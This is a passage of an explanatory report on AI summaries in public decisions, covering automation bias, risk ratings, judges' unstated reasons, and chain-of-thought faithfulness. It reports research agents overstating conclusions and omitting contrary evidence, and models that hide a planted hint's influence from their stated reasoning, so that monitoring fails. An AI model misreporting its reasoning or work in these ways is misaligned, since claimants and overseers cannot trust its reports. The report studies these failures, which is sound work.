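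Of these tests, those in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) used the newest models. They covered research reports that AI systems compile from many documents. For each main conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents, another collected evidence against or limiting it, and a model scored from 1 to 5 how far the conclusion overstated the evidence. For every system on every set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, which Singha Roy and colleagues treat as materially misleading. The share was 25–27% for GPT Sol 5.6 and 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5. At most about 1% of either model's conclusions scored 5, the score that covers outright inventions. These rates don't carry over to summaries of a single case file, and an agent told to look for objections will usually find some. Still,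 the main fault was leaving out conditions and contrary evidence. Of the systems tested, GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

None of these researchers gave the same task to several generations of models, so their results don't give a rate of decline. The evidence does suggest that fabrications have become rare in the best models, while omissions remain common.

If an agency used AI to check its summaries, its statistics could easily make them look better than they are. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight versions of an AI judge on pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with an error. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the two apart when the error was added or altered text, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a removed fact. Guessing would score 0.50. Such a checker would detect a fall in invented details but miss most omissions.

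### How a risk rating changes scrutiny

From 2015, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red by risk. The rating depended partly on nationality, and the Home Office kept an undisclosed list of nationalities that counted against an applicant. Officers gave red applications more scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office did not accept the allegations, but it withdrew the tool in August 2020 and promised to redesign the process, so no court ruled on whether the tool was lawful.

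In the invented visa office, extra time alone doubled the refusal rate. Seeing the rating may also change how an officer interprets a defect. The officer might take a large unexplained deposit for borrowed money if the application is rated red, but for a gift from a relative if it is rated green.

Ratings can also produce the evidence later used to justify them. Suppose the invented office had flagged one nationality instead of a random half of the applicants. At the end of the year, that nationality would have twice everyone else's refusal rate, even though its applications were no weaker. If the office then used past refusals to set the next year's ratings, it would flag the same nationality again, now with a year of data to support the decision. The campaigners argued that the UK tool contained this kind of feedback loop.

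A high refusal rate among red applications doesn't prove that the rating caused the refusals, because a tool that correctly picked out weak applications would produce the same figures. To tell the difference, the Home Office could have sent a random sample of red applications through the ordinary queue, without telling the officers, and compared the refusal rates.

Canada's triage of visitor visa applications mainly reduces scrutiny for some applicants. The immigration department, IRCC, began using it in 2018 for online applications from China and India and later extended it to other countries. Software built partly from officers' past decisions identifies routine applications and approves them on eligibility, which includes whether the visitor can pay for the trip and is likely to leave. An officer still checks whether these applicants are inadmissible, for example because of a criminal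 record. Officers assess everyone else in full, and the software cannot refuse anyone.

This protects applicants from an automated refusal, but those outside the routine group have more chances to fail because they must pass an officer's eligibility assessment that routine applicants skip. If past officers more readily approved people who had travelled widely, the software may learn to treat such people as routine, and a first-time traveller with the same savings will have to convince an officer.

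Chinook's indicators and keywords come from experienced officers, not from a model, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee. If an application triggers one of these flags, the flag appears in the notes in the main case system, so a refused applicant who obtains those notes may learn about it. But IRCC withholds the keywords connected to investigations and risk profiles to avoid helping fraudsters. It also keeps no global statistics on how often the flags are used, which makes it hard for anyone, including the department, to find out whether flagged applicants are refused more often than similar unflagged applicants.

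## Do people notice when machine-prepared material is wrong or incomplete?

A faulty summary does no harm if the official notices the fault in time, but automation bias makes that less likely. This bias takes two forms. An official may act on something false in the machine's output, as an officer may have done with Kémy Adé's invented job duties, or may fail to act because the machine flagged no problem. The second could happen in the benefit case, where nothing in the summary gives the official a reason to look for a rheumatologist's letter.

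*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with a simulated flight task in which some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). They did worse at monitoring than participants with no aid. The claimant's 80-page file is like those instruments, since anyone who checks it can find the letter.

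Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and explained over-reliance on automation by how people divide their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their analysis shows that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else to think about. Agencies buy summarising software for officials who have many other demands on their attention.

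The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably.

### Biased recommendations

Most experiments on automation bias test recommendations about what to decide, rather than summaries of the case. A person can check a recommendation against the evidence, but a summary may be the only evidence they look at.

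Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people in the US screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth therefore had to favour one group. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, so they could set how strongly those recommendations favoured either group.

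For highly paid jobs, participants without a recommendation favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. Participants also matched a milder bias almost exactly, favouring White candidates 75% of the time when the AI preferred them about 74% of the time. People who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them to some extent. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates, this group was 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for highly paid jobs than with no AI.

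The four candidates in each round were equally qualified, so even a careful participant could reasonably have used the AI's recommendation to break the tie. The bias appears only across many rounds. The experiment can't show whether participants would have followed a recommendation that the résumés contradicted.

In medicine, researchers have tested recommendations that did not fit the evidence. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the respiratory failure. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage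 points, but predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, even though the clinicians could see the patient's results.

Some of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the AI's predictions. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with these explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the advice one group received, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with error-free advice. The trial took place in Pakistan in the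 summer of 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Because it had no group without ChatGPT, some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group, not only from bad advice misleading the other.

### Faulty summaries

Fewer researchers have planted faults in the summary itself. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports on a test in which researchers inserted errors, such as wrong chemotherapy regimens and mismatched laboratory values, into simulated hospital discharge summaries. Oncology specialists detected 47.8% of the errors on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 97.8%. The AI's score is encouraging, but it applies only to errors inserted into the text. In the earlier test with clinical notes, AI judges did far worse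 when the fault was a removed fact.

How well people spot errors depends heavily on what they are given to check with. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave 162 members of the public tables of facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Participants marked each entry as correct or incorrect, and the researchers had arranged for about 30% to be wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, and the third saw a second AI's explanation of it.

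| Material for checking | Time per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Wrong entries accepted (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 26% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 60% |

The estimates in the last column are calculated from the experiment's overall figures. The group with AI explanations accepted 86.5% of all entries and judged 80.8% correctly. If 30% of the entries were wrong, this group must have accepted about 98% of the correct entries and 60% of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives the estimates for the other groups.

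The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. When most of the material is right, people who accept nearly everything still have high overall accuracy. An agency that measured only overall accuracy might therefore choose the AI explanations, which were the fastest option, without realising that its staff were accepting most of the wrong entries.

The researchers had instructed the second AI to justify every entry, right or wrong, although it sometimes flagged a wrong one anyway. A neutral checker might mislead people less. But participants did not know about that instruction. They had read that a different AI would check the entry and explain whether it thought the entry was correct, and an agency might well describe such a tool to its staff in the same way.

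Irons and colleagues also discarded a participant's answers on any article the participant was supposed to check in full but never opened. Their results therefore show how well people find errors once they open the source, but not how often they would open it in an office. The task didn't test whether people notice omissions, since every entry was a statement that participants could look up.

Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026), in *Law or Flaw*, studied a situation closer to the benefit case. They gave criminal justice students either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, and asked both groups the same questions. The students with the summary could not answer correctly or fully, because it lacked the detail and nuance of the excerpt. This was not necessarily automation bias, since they had no original to check. Even careful readers would have the same problem if they had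 only the summary.

People can resist a misleading summary if they also read the original. In *First Impressions*, 278 people judged four products from a description, an AI summary and four customer reviews. The researchers made positive and negative versions of Amazon's real summaries, so that a camera was "easy to use" in one and difficult to use in the other. They paired each version with favourable or unfavourable reviews. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants' judgements moved further towards the reviews.

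A summary moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar effect in either position. This suggests that although an official will usually read the summary first, when it has the most influence, reading the file afterwards can still correct a false impression.

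However, four reviews take only a minute or two to read, far less than an 80-page file. A reversed summary also openly contradicts unfavourable reviews, a conflict that is hard to miss. But an official could notice that a summary omits the rheumatologist's letter only after reaching the letter on page 61.

*For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, finds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. It also gives good evidence for human checking in general. Checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Unlike a benefits official, though, doctors checking notes of their own appointments can also rely on memory.

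Omissions are hard to spot, so counts that rely on readers' reports may be too low. Kahl and colleagues analysed comments from ten San Diego doctors, who noticed, for example, that a summary had changed a patient's heart-valve narrowing from "moderate" to "severe". The doctors also reported missing information 46 times, but they may have overlooked other omissions.

### Evidence against general over-reliance

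Not every experiment finds that people defer to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction along with warning signs from other sources. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants, including the civil servants, were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

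This is good evidence that people don't defer to machines more than to human experts. It doesn't show that they check machine output well, because they may follow a human expert's mistaken advice just as readily. The claimant with the missing letter loses whether the official trusts software summaries more than a colleague's or trusts both equally.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants in the second experiment did, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but the civil servants in the third did not. The third experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, officials' habits can improve,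 but a routine warning may not be enough to change them.

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) found that some machine assistance saves time with no measurable drawback. In 2022, they gave 206 US law students three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The students answered detailed questions about each complaint and judged whether the plaintiff should win. They had a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the words that had most influenced the summary, both, or neither.

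Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups, and the assistance did not shift the students' views on who should win. Highlighting alone cut the average time by about 30%, from over 22 minutes to under 16. The summary alone did not significantly reduce it. In a companion study, highlighting did not change how students divided their reading time between sections of the complaints. This eases the worry that highlighting keywords makes officials neglect the rest of a file, at least for short documents that someone has to read anyway.

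Nielsen and colleagues tested only good summaries, so the students had no bad ones to catch. The researchers chose from the 58 complaints, out of 100, whose summaries two attorneys had both approved for publication. The full complaint also stayed on the screen, and the students had to read it to answer the questions, which required details that a one-sentence summary could not supply, such as the state in which a company had its address for legal documents. An agency could copy that arrangement by requiring officials to record facts that are in the file but not in the summary, though this would take up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

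### Judges with an AI assistant

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial of generative AI in courts, in which judges used it in real cases. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The largest group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. A second group received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. JudgeGPT combined models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with a search of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes.

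Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. Going from no such judges to the median district's share, about 20%, corresponded to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, by less than 1% for a typical increase in exposure. Losing parties might have appealed more often if the judges had worked faster by accepting bad AI output. The fall was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections, so it is safest to conclude only that appeals did not rise.

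This is some reassurance about gross errors, because a party who submitted an important letter would probably notice if the judgment ignored it, and could appeal. But an appeal rate measures how often people object, whether or not they are right. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet count how many decisions higher courts reversed, because such appeals may take years. The extra cases that judges resolved may also have been simpler ones that fewer people would contest.

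The researchers measured reliance from the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT. Nearly 60% of the prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. About a fifth asked for help with tasks such as editing or formatting an order, where the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion. In another fifth, judges delegated more substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or producing the reasoning. These figures don't measure whether judges checked the answers. The trial included no planted errors, and the researchers did not count how often a judge adopted a false or incomplete answer.

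The researchers compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the trial began. An AI evaluator preferred the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and specific training, and in 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. The evaluator agreed with experienced lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But comparing opinions is a way of reviewing stated reasons, so it would not reveal that a summary had left out a document.

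The specific training included safeguards against false AI answers, and it steered judges away from asking the assistant open-ended legal questions, where such answers are a particular risk. It also increased their use of the assistant for summaries. The shift was sensible if the main danger is invented law, but it makes it more important that judges can spot an incomplete summary, which the trial did not test.

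### What does "an officer verified the content" mean?

A statement like the one in Adé's refusal letter can show that the department gave an officer the job of checking and that the officer accepted responsibility for the result, but not how the officer checked or how well.

Verifying generated "content" does not reveal what was left out. If done properly, checking each sentence of a summary against the file would have caught Adé's invented duties. To find an omission, an officer has to read the file and ask what the summary lacks. In the benefit case, an official could check every sentence perfectly, truthfully report having verified all the generated content, and never learn of the rheumatologist's letter.

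Suppose again that 5% of summaries, or 50 in every 1,000, leave out a material fact. If officers check only the sentences in the summary, all 50 omissions remain. If they also search the files and find half of the omissions, 25 remain. The oncology specialists also found about half of the inserted errors. Applicants in both cases would receive letters with the same statement, although the risk of a remaining omission would be twice as high in the first case.

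A record that someone approved the material doesn't show that they checked it. Medical Economics (2026) describes a University of California, Davis pilot of AI-drafted medical notes, in which 94.7% of the notes were free of serious errors and clinicians signed nearly 15% with no edits. Some of those clinicians may have read every word and found nothing to change, while others may have signed without reading, but the signed notes look the same. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need to know at least whether the clinician opened the note and for how long, and even a long reading would not prove that the clinician looked for what was missing. Because most drafts are sound, a clinician who stops reading them may not find out for a long time that this was a mistake.

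## Do people's written reasons reveal what influenced them?

A signature doesn't show how an official used a summary, so a reviewer has to rely on what the official wrote about the decision. In the benefit case, the official wrote honest reasons, and the fault was in the summary. But people may also leave out something they did see, sometimes because they don't know it influenced them. Psychologists have studied this for decades, and legal researchers have more recently run experiments on judges.

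### Explaining a choice

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have mattered, almost everyone said no.

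Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing their own thinking. Their explanations are then right only when the real influence is obvious and plausible. In another of their experiments, students read a passage from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. A description of the baby's messy crib, which some versions left out, made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect.

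This complicates the review of stated reasons, because a reviewer judging whether an official's reasons are plausible may be relying on the same common-sense theory that the official used to write them.

The stockings experiment has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several influences, so a shopper who cited something else could have been partly right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, objects that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. Shoppers might be able to observe how they decided without knowing what caused them to decide that way. Introspection may therefore be reliable about the process, but a reviewer looking for hidden influence needs to know the causes.

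The stockings experiment could show an influence only across the whole group, since any one shopper might have picked the right-hand pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch false explanations in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

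Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. Counting participants who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more. Participants missed swaps between similar faces no more often than those between dissimilar ones. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

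Most participants justified a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally picked, so their explanations still partly reflected the real choice. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of swapped and real choices. Someone judging the explanations by how sincere and specific they sounded therefore could not have told which were false.

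Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too embarrassed to say so. The effect does not depend on photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly switched jams and teas, and participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

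Still, few people care much which stranger's face or which jam they picked, and an official who had refused a claim would probably notice if the decision letter granted it. The experiments show that people can give convincing reasons for a choice they never made, but not that the reasons they ordinarily give are false.

### One appeal, two defendants

Judges might explain themselves better than shoppers, since they have legal training and a duty to give reasons. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges had the parties' arguments, a statement of agreed facts, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and one earlier ruling. At the end, they wrote brief reasons for their decisions.

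The defendant was the most senior officer in the army of a country neighbouring Bosnia. He had overseen the supply of ammunition, fuel and training to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was committing atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. Both sides agreed that his help was not "specifically directed" at the crimes, so the appeal depended on whether the law requires that it be.

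Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied which earlier ruling and which defendant each judge received. Some judges received a ruling that rejected the "specifically directed" requirement, and others received one that seemed to accept it, though neither ruling settled the case. Some had as their defendant Ante Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Others had Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had told the trial court that his only regret about the war was that it had not killed more of Serbia's enemies. Vuković's attitude, though repugnant, had no bearing on the legal meaning of aiding and abetting.

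The study's *Online Appendix* prints every judge's decision and reasons, which give these totals for convictions upheld:

| Defendant | Earlier ruling favours conviction | Earlier ruling favours acquittal | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 4 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both | 11 of 18 (61%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

The judges upheld Vuković's conviction more often than Horvat's, by 45 percentage points. The earlier ruling had no detectable effect. Law professors who read a description of the experiment had wrongly predicted that the ruling would matter more than the defendant.

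The written reasons fit the professors' prediction much better than they fit the decisions. Twenty of the 32 judges mentioned the earlier ruling. Others discussed the wording of the statute, or worried that a broad rule would make it a crime to supply any army at war. Spamann and Klöhn report that no judge mentioned the defendants' characteristics in the written reasons. One judge came close, upholding Horvat's conviction and dismissing "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

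A reviewer reading the decisions could not have told which ones Vuković's character had affected, even with the papers that described his attitude. If 41% of the judges would have upheld the conviction whoever the defendant was, then about six of the 13 who upheld Vuković's would have done so anyway, and his character led the other seven or so to uphold it. All but one of the 13 gave reasons, and those reasons were legal.

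A judge who disliked Vuković may have found his lawyers' argument less convincing as a result, and sincerely reported that it was unconvincing. The dislike would then be an unverbalised influence, but the stated reasons wouldn't be post hoc rationalisation, because the judge wouldn't have settled on the result before finding them. The experiment can't distinguish this from post hoc rationalisation or deliberate concealment.

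### How far can 32 judges take us?

With so few judges, the size of the gap is very uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 67 points. Three judges also seem to have entered the wrong decision, since their reasons support the opposite one. Correcting these would give 9 of 17 for Horvat and 14 of 15 for Vuković, which would still leave a gap of 40 points. One judge recorded as not upholding Horvat's conviction wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a judgment. The two defendants differed in nationality, career and attitude, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

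Later experiments suggest that 45 points is well above the usual effect. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries. The gap between the defendants was nine points and narrowly missed statistical significance. The nine-point figure includes 29 US judges, so the gap elsewhere was probably smaller. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions.

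*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 of the US judges with 91 students at elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the earlier ruling and not their sympathies, as did the AI model GPT-4o in Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025). The students' written reasons also differed from the judges'. In an experiment summarised by Temple Law School, however, lawyers' cultural values did not affect their answers to legal problems, while law students showed nearly as much cultural bias as the general public. That result counts against the idea that experience makes lawyers more confident in following their sense of justice.

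These results leave it unclear how often sympathy sways judges. They do less to weaken the claim that written reasons can omit what influenced a decision, because an experiment that finds no influence can't show whether judges would have disclosed one. Sympathy had a large influence on the 32 US judges, but it was almost entirely missing from what they wrote.

### Legal arguments for either result

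Judges can find legal arguments to justify biased decisions. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) report experiments in which factors outside the law influenced serving Chinese judges. The judges then used a range of legal techniques to justify the biased results.

The US judges' reasons show how flexible such techniques can be. *Dicta* are remarks in a ruling that were not necessary to decide the case, so later courts may disregard them. One judge upheld Horvat's conviction after dismissing the ruling that favoured Horvat as "merely dicta and not controlling". Another, upholding Vuković's, conceded that the ruling against Vuković was also dicta but thought that it "should be transformed into decisional law". Neither judge was necessarily biased. The ruling against Vuković discussed the question at length, while the one that favoured Horvat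 mentioned it in passing, which is a legitimate reason to treat them differently. But a reviewer who found either argument sound would still not know what led the judge to choose it.

Judges may also omit an influence because the rules discourage them from mentioning it. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite most earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave the war crimes appeal to 48 Chinese judges, each with one of three earlier rulings. Judges given a ruling that strongly favoured the defendant overturned the conviction 60% of the time, compared with 14% and 18% for the other two rulings. Only 29% of the judges mentioned the earlier ruling in their reasons.

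The computer logged what the judges read. They spent 13% of their time on the earlier ruling and 4% on statutes, and 68% of them opened the ruling before the statute. The log is evidence only that they read the ruling, and the randomised comparison was needed to show that it changed their decisions. That difference may be due to chance, because precedent had little or no effect across the seven countries combined, and one country in seven could stand out by luck. If the effect is real, this experiment is the closest of these to the problem of machine-assembled inputs, because the judges used a document that affected the result and most of them didn't mention it, though they presumably knew they had read it.

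### Does writing reasons improve the decision?

Having to write reasons might improve a decision even if those reasons are a poor guide to what influenced it. Engel (2007) wrote a book chapter on the psychological case for obliging judges to write reasons. People who must justify a decision may think harder about it and drop a conclusion they can't defend.

There is some evidence that writing reasons reduces bias. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) gave serving Chinese judges material designed to make them dislike a defendant. Judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than judges who decided straight away. But in a second experiment, making judges take time to deliberate had a similar effect. The benefit may therefore come from slowing down, in which case an authority could get much of it without requiring written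 reasons.

It also matters whether the reasons are written before or after the decision. Liu's judges wrote theirs before deciding, but an official who decides in two minutes and then fills in the reasons may have lost the chance to reconsider. In a third experiment, Liu found that delegating the writing of reasons, as many judges do to law clerks, reinforced the judges' biases. Liu did not test software, but an official who lets an AI model draft the refusal letter is delegating in much the same way.

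In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four experiments to test whether giving reasons affects people's willingness to depart from a formal legal rule when it seems unfair in the case at hand. Lawyers would disagree about whether stricter obedience to the rule is an improvement. In the benefit example, an official who had to write reasons might apply the eligibility rules more exactly but be less willing to make a sensible exception.

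All of this concerns how writing reasons affects the writer, which is separate from whether the reasons inform a reviewer. Suppose prejudice against the claimant's neighbourhood determines 10 of every 100 refusals, and making officials write reasons first halves this to 5. Five claimants benefit, which is a good argument for the requirement. But in the remaining five cases, officials may still cite a normal gait and steady improvement, as they do in sound refusals, and a reviewer would be no better able to recognise the prejudiced decisions.

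Written reasons can also show a reader a mistake that writing them didn't prevent. The reasons in Kémy Adé's case listed invented job duties as hers, which let her see the mistake.

Careful deliberation also doesn't supply missing evidence. Spending an hour writing reasons from the two-page summary would help the claimant only if it led the official to go back to the file. The official might do so because it felt risky to write that "the evidence" showed no lasting limit after reading only a summary of it. Liu's experiments did not test whether writing reasons has this effect.

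### From sympathetic defendants to AI summaries

These researchers varied the position of stockings, the photograph in someone's hand, a defendant's character or an earlier ruling. None of them gave people a machine-made summary and then looked for its influence in their reasons. The judges could in principle have reported what influenced them, because it was on the screen in front of them. The benefits official never saw the rheumatologist's letter, and these experiments provide little evidence about omissions like that.

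They are more relevant to flags, order and tone, which officials do see. An officer swayed by a red risk rating may cite an unexplained bank deposit instead of the rating. An official who first reads about "steady improvement" may see everything after it as less serious without realizing it, like the shoppers choosing stockings. An agency could test for this by giving officials the same summary with the "steady improvement" paragraph randomly placed at the top or bottom, then comparing their decisions and reasons.

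The comparison with judges may be too pessimistic in one respect. A judge has good reason not to admit that a defendant's hateful remarks mattered, but an official who relies on an approved summary has done nothing shameful and might readily mention it. But the Chinese judges probably also knew what they were leaving out, and they were following the conventions of their courts. Officials may likewise leave out the software if their authority's template for refusal letters covers only the evidence and the rule.

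## Do AI models' stated reasons reveal what influenced them?

An AI model that decides a claim, or drafts the refusal letter for an official, can also leave out of its reasons something that changed its answer. Models are easier to test for this than judges, who remember earlier cases when they decide new ones. A researcher can put the same question to a model thousands of times, changing one detail, and the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts. Many models also write a chain of thought before they answer, so a researcher can compare the decision with both the chain of thought and the final explanation.

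### The hint experiment

Most of these tests use a planted hint. Suppose a model answers 700 questions correctly. A researcher then asks them again, adding each time that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer. The model keeps its right answer on 540 questions, switches to the professor's answer on 120, and switches to some other wrong answer on 40. Of the chains of thought for the 120 questions where it switched to the professor's answer, 30 credit the professor, so the model's faithfulness score is 30/120, or 25%.

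The 540 unchanged answers don't count, because nothing suggests that the hint affected them. The 40 don't count either, because the hint pointed to a different answer. *CRoS* (2026) scores models this way and also uses open-ended questions, because a model could choose the hinted multiple-choice option by guessing.

Some of the 120 switches may still be due to chance. If the researcher repeated the questions without the hint and the model still switched to the professor's answer on 20 of them, the hint would account for only about 100 of the 120, and the score would rise to 30/100, or 30%. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) build this correction into their measure in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). They also point out that the experiment can't show which individual answers the hint changed. Because a score of 30%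 is an average, a claimant can't use it to determine whether the reasons in one refusal letter are faithful.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

An early test of AI models resembled the stockings experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples, arranged so that the correct option in the examples always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question too. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

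Models may explain their answers by guessing at plausible reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. Barez and colleagues describe a study that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations. When asked how it found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is how people usually explain addition.

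Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reviewer who trusted the more detailed explanation would often have been misled.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The 498 questions covered school and university subjects, and the six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and an answer obtained without authorisation. Models acknowledged the hint's influence at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

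Some of DeepSeek's rise from 39% to 89.9% may be real progress, but some may come from differences in scoring, because deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgement. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues used a fourth method. The range across current models is the safer finding. An agency can't assume that a new model discloses its influences as often as the last one did, or as often as a rival of the same size.

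Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young summarises a logic-puzzle test in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, models may be least likely to mention material they treat as reliable, which for a model deciding benefit claims would normally include an official summary.

Barez and colleagues cite a warning from other researchers that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful models are, an objection that applies to all of these scores. A chain of thought has to be selective, and one that leaves out a hint may still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. For example, a physiotherapist's report may have mattered just as the model described, even if the model didn't mention that a risk flag mattered too. That chain of thought would help someone check the reasoning about the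 physiotherapy, but a reviewer looking for hidden influence needs to know that the flag mattered.

### What the final answer leaves out

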